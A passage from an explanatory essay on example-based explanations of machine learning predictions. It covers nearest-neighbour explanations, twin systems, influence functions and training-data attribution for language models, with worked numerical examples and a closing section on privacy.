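Dodge and colleagues found this kind of contradiction often in their real data. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people had the outcome that the model predicted. For 24%, the share was between 45% and 55%, which gives the prediction hardly any support. Identical people were common because the model's five features allow only 200 combinations, with an average of about 21 training cases for each.

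The prediction can be right even if similar cases contradict it. If 56% were the true rate for people like Iliana, a group of ten would still include four or fewer reoffenders about a quarter of the time. Even if seven of the ten had reoffended, in agreement with the prediction, the explanation would still be unsound, because the model would have reached its answer by multiplying odds.

The best reply is that the sentence about the ten people is a true statement about the data, but is unsound when someone reads it as the model's reason. Binns and colleagues' explanation for Sarah encouraged that reading with the claim that the decision "was based on thousands of similar cases". A heading such as "What happened to similar people" would make no false claim about the model, and a judge who saw the 40% would have a useful warning that the prediction has little support.

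The same reply applies to the prototypes and criticisms of a dataset, which make no claim about any model. Dodge's objection doesn't apply to classifiers that decide by prototypes, such as ProtoPNet, for a different reason. Their similarity scores are part of the calculation, even if people don't always see the resemblance. The objection is strongest against nearest neighbours added afterwards to a separate model.

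### Using the network's own weights

Twin systems are designed to make those neighbours more faithful to the model. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) defines them as a neural network paired with a separate case-based system that uses the same data. The network makes the prediction, and the case-based system finds examples to explain it, using information about what the network has learned.

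Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compare cases by what each feature contributes to the output. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the contribution of feature $i$ and the distance between a past case $x$ and a new case $q$ are

$$c_i(x) = w_i x_i, \qquad d(x,q) = \lVert c(x) - c(q) \rVert$$

Suppose a lender's model adds 2 points for each year in a job and 0.1 points for each year of age, and approves anyone with at least 10 points:

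| Person | Years in job | Age | Contributions | Total | Raw distance from applicant | Contribution distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 1 | 30 | 2 and 3 | 5 (refused) | | |
| Past case A | 1 | 50 | 2 and 5 | 7 (refused) | 20 | 2 |
| Past case B | 6 | 30 | 12 and 3 | 15 (approved) | 5 | 10 |

The nearest case by raw distance is B, whom the model would approve, but the nearest by contributions is A, whom the model would refuse for much the same reason as the applicant. Comparing contributions therefore answers Dodge's objection that distance doesn't take the boundary into account, at least for a linear model. A neural network has no single weight for each feature, so Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions by working backwards from its output. Poché and colleagues caution that other researchers doubt that these estimates capture what happens inside a network.

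Kenny and Keane tested how often the nearest cases gave the same answer as the network. On seven tables of data, the best version agreed with the network an average of 99.0% of the time, compared with 91.1% for unweighted neighbours. In five tests on images, the figures were 99.6% and 84.9%. They had first removed the training cases that the network misclassified, and agreement was lower when those cases were left in.

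High agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the contributions already give the twin system a good deal of information about the label it is supposed to match. In the lending example, adding the applicant's contributions, 2 and 3, shows that the model refuses the loan. When there are several classes, Kenny and Keane also calculate each case's contributions towards the class the network predicted for it.

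Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the retrieved cases affected the decision. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, the network reads a handwritten 6 as a 0, and the three nearest cases are 0s that look like 6s. They think these cases make the mistake reasonable. The odd-looking 0s may have caused the mistake, but the network might have made it without them. Kenny and Keane describe their approach as much closer to justifying an output than to revealing how the system reached it.

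### Which training points changed the answer?

The direct way to find out whether the odd 0s caused the mistake is to remove them, train the network again and see what it does with the 6. This takes too long to repeat for every training point. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. If $L$ is the loss, a measure of the model's error, then removing training point $z$ changes the loss on a test point by approximately

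$$\frac{1}{n}\ \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training points. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ shows how the loss on $z$ responds to a small change in each parameter. The Hessian $H$ measures the curvature of the training loss, and higher curvature means that removing $z$ moves the parameters less. The product $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)/n$ estimates how far the parameters would move without $z$, and the remaining gradient converts this into a change in the test loss. A positive result means that $z$ helped. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives a similar reading for text classifiers, in which removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

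The five photographs with brightness 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20 show how influence differs from similarity. Suppose a model has one parameter and predicts the average brightness, 6, for every new photograph. If the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian is 1 and each gradient is 6 minus the photograph's brightness. By the formula, removing the photograph at 20 would change the prediction by an estimated (6 − 20)/5 = −2.8. The true change is −3.5, because the other four average 2.5. For the photograph at 4, the estimated change is 0.4 and the true change is 0.5. So if a new photograph has brightness 4, the training photograph at 4 is the most similar, but the one at 20 has seven times as much influence on the prediction.

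Koh and Liang also found, in a real network, that the training images that influence a decision need not resemble the case being decided. They trained two models to tell dogs from fish and compared them on an image of a fish that both classified correctly. One was a support vector machine that compares pixels, and training images that looked very different from the fish had almost no influence on its prediction. The other was built on a large image-recognition network. There, influence depended much less on pixel distance, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. A search for similar cases would have missed those dogs, because the network's representations of them were also very different from its representation of the fish.

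In other cases, the similar examples are the influential ones. Koh and Liang removed most of the children from a set of hospital records, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital. A model trained on the remaining records made many mistakes about children. For one of these mistakes, which they chose to examine, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Here the examples pointed to the cause of the mistake, which the researchers had introduced deliberately.

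Influence functions identify a training point but not what the model learned from it, so a person shown a dog photograph that helped the model classify a fish has to guess why it helped. They also estimate the effect of removing only one point at a time. If a network learned what an X-ray looks like from a thousand nearly identical photographs, each would get a low score because removing it alone would change almost nothing, even though the network couldn't recognise X-rays without the group.

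The estimate can also be wrong. The formula assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters, which is rarely true of neural networks. Koh and Liang compared their estimates with actual retraining for a small network that broke this assumption, and found a correlation of 0.86 for the 100 most influential points. For language models, however, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting training data.

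### Tracing the output of language models

The difference between similar and influential examples is easier to measure in large language models, because it is clear whether a passage states a fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 365 million passages of web text, then searched all the passages for the sources of 5,415 facts, such as the country a college is in.

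"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compared two similarity searches with its own gradient-based method, TrackStar. To measure influence, the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the right answer's probability |
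|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Similarity of text embeddings | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Word matching was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model more. Many of TrackStar's passages gave only indirect support, such as one stating that a Dutch man was born in Amsterdam when the question was about his native language. In a separate test on sentences from Wikipedia, even sentences known to state the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar chose (0.52% against 0.90%).

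The extra training step measures how a passage would change the finished model, which may differ from how it changed the model during the original training. If a model already reproduces a fact reliably, training it on another statement of that fact changes it little. The gap between similarity and influence may also be smaller in today's models. Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar selected stated the fact more often as models became larger and trained for longer, though the match was still far from complete for their largest model.

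More recent work supports distinguishing similarity from influence. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of ranking training examples on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Some methods used gradients, while others used the model's internal states, separate text embeddings or shared words. Agreement between these types of method was low and depended on the task, but it was consistent across models. Even methods of the same type agreed only moderately. A developer therefore can't assume that a search for similar text, which takes little compute, will give the same ranking as an estimate of influence. The study doesn't show which ranking is right, because it had no retrained models to check them against.

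Influential examples sometimes resemble the input, but only on the surface. *Concept Influence* (2026) cites evidence that the most influential examples in language tasks often share many words with the input, while in image models they are often outliers. To reduce the effect of shared wording, it proposes tracing a concept inside the model, rather than a single output, back to the training data.

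Several recent papers use similarity while acknowledging that it doesn't show what caused an output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves training text whose internal representation is close to that of the output, and calls this "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) similarly notes that searches for matching word sequences can cover trillions of words but don't support causal claims.

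### Private and unavailable data

Dodge's last objection is practical: someone has to keep the training data, be able to search it, and have permission to show it. Chang and colleagues show that even a large collection of web text can be searched, though their index took up 87 terabytes. Permission is a harder problem. Claire's story reveals how she drives and that she had an accident, and removing her name may not be enough if her age, habits and location identify her.

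Counts reveal less about people than their individual stories do. Saying that four of ten identical people reoffended doesn't reveal any one person's record. But if only one person in the data matches, the count reveals that person's outcome.

How much privacy limits an explanation depends on what the example is for. A hospital that wants to show typical patients could choose prototypes only from those who consent, because many patients can represent the same group. But if the hospital wants to show the training case that most influenced a decision and that patient refuses, any other case it shows will have had less influence.
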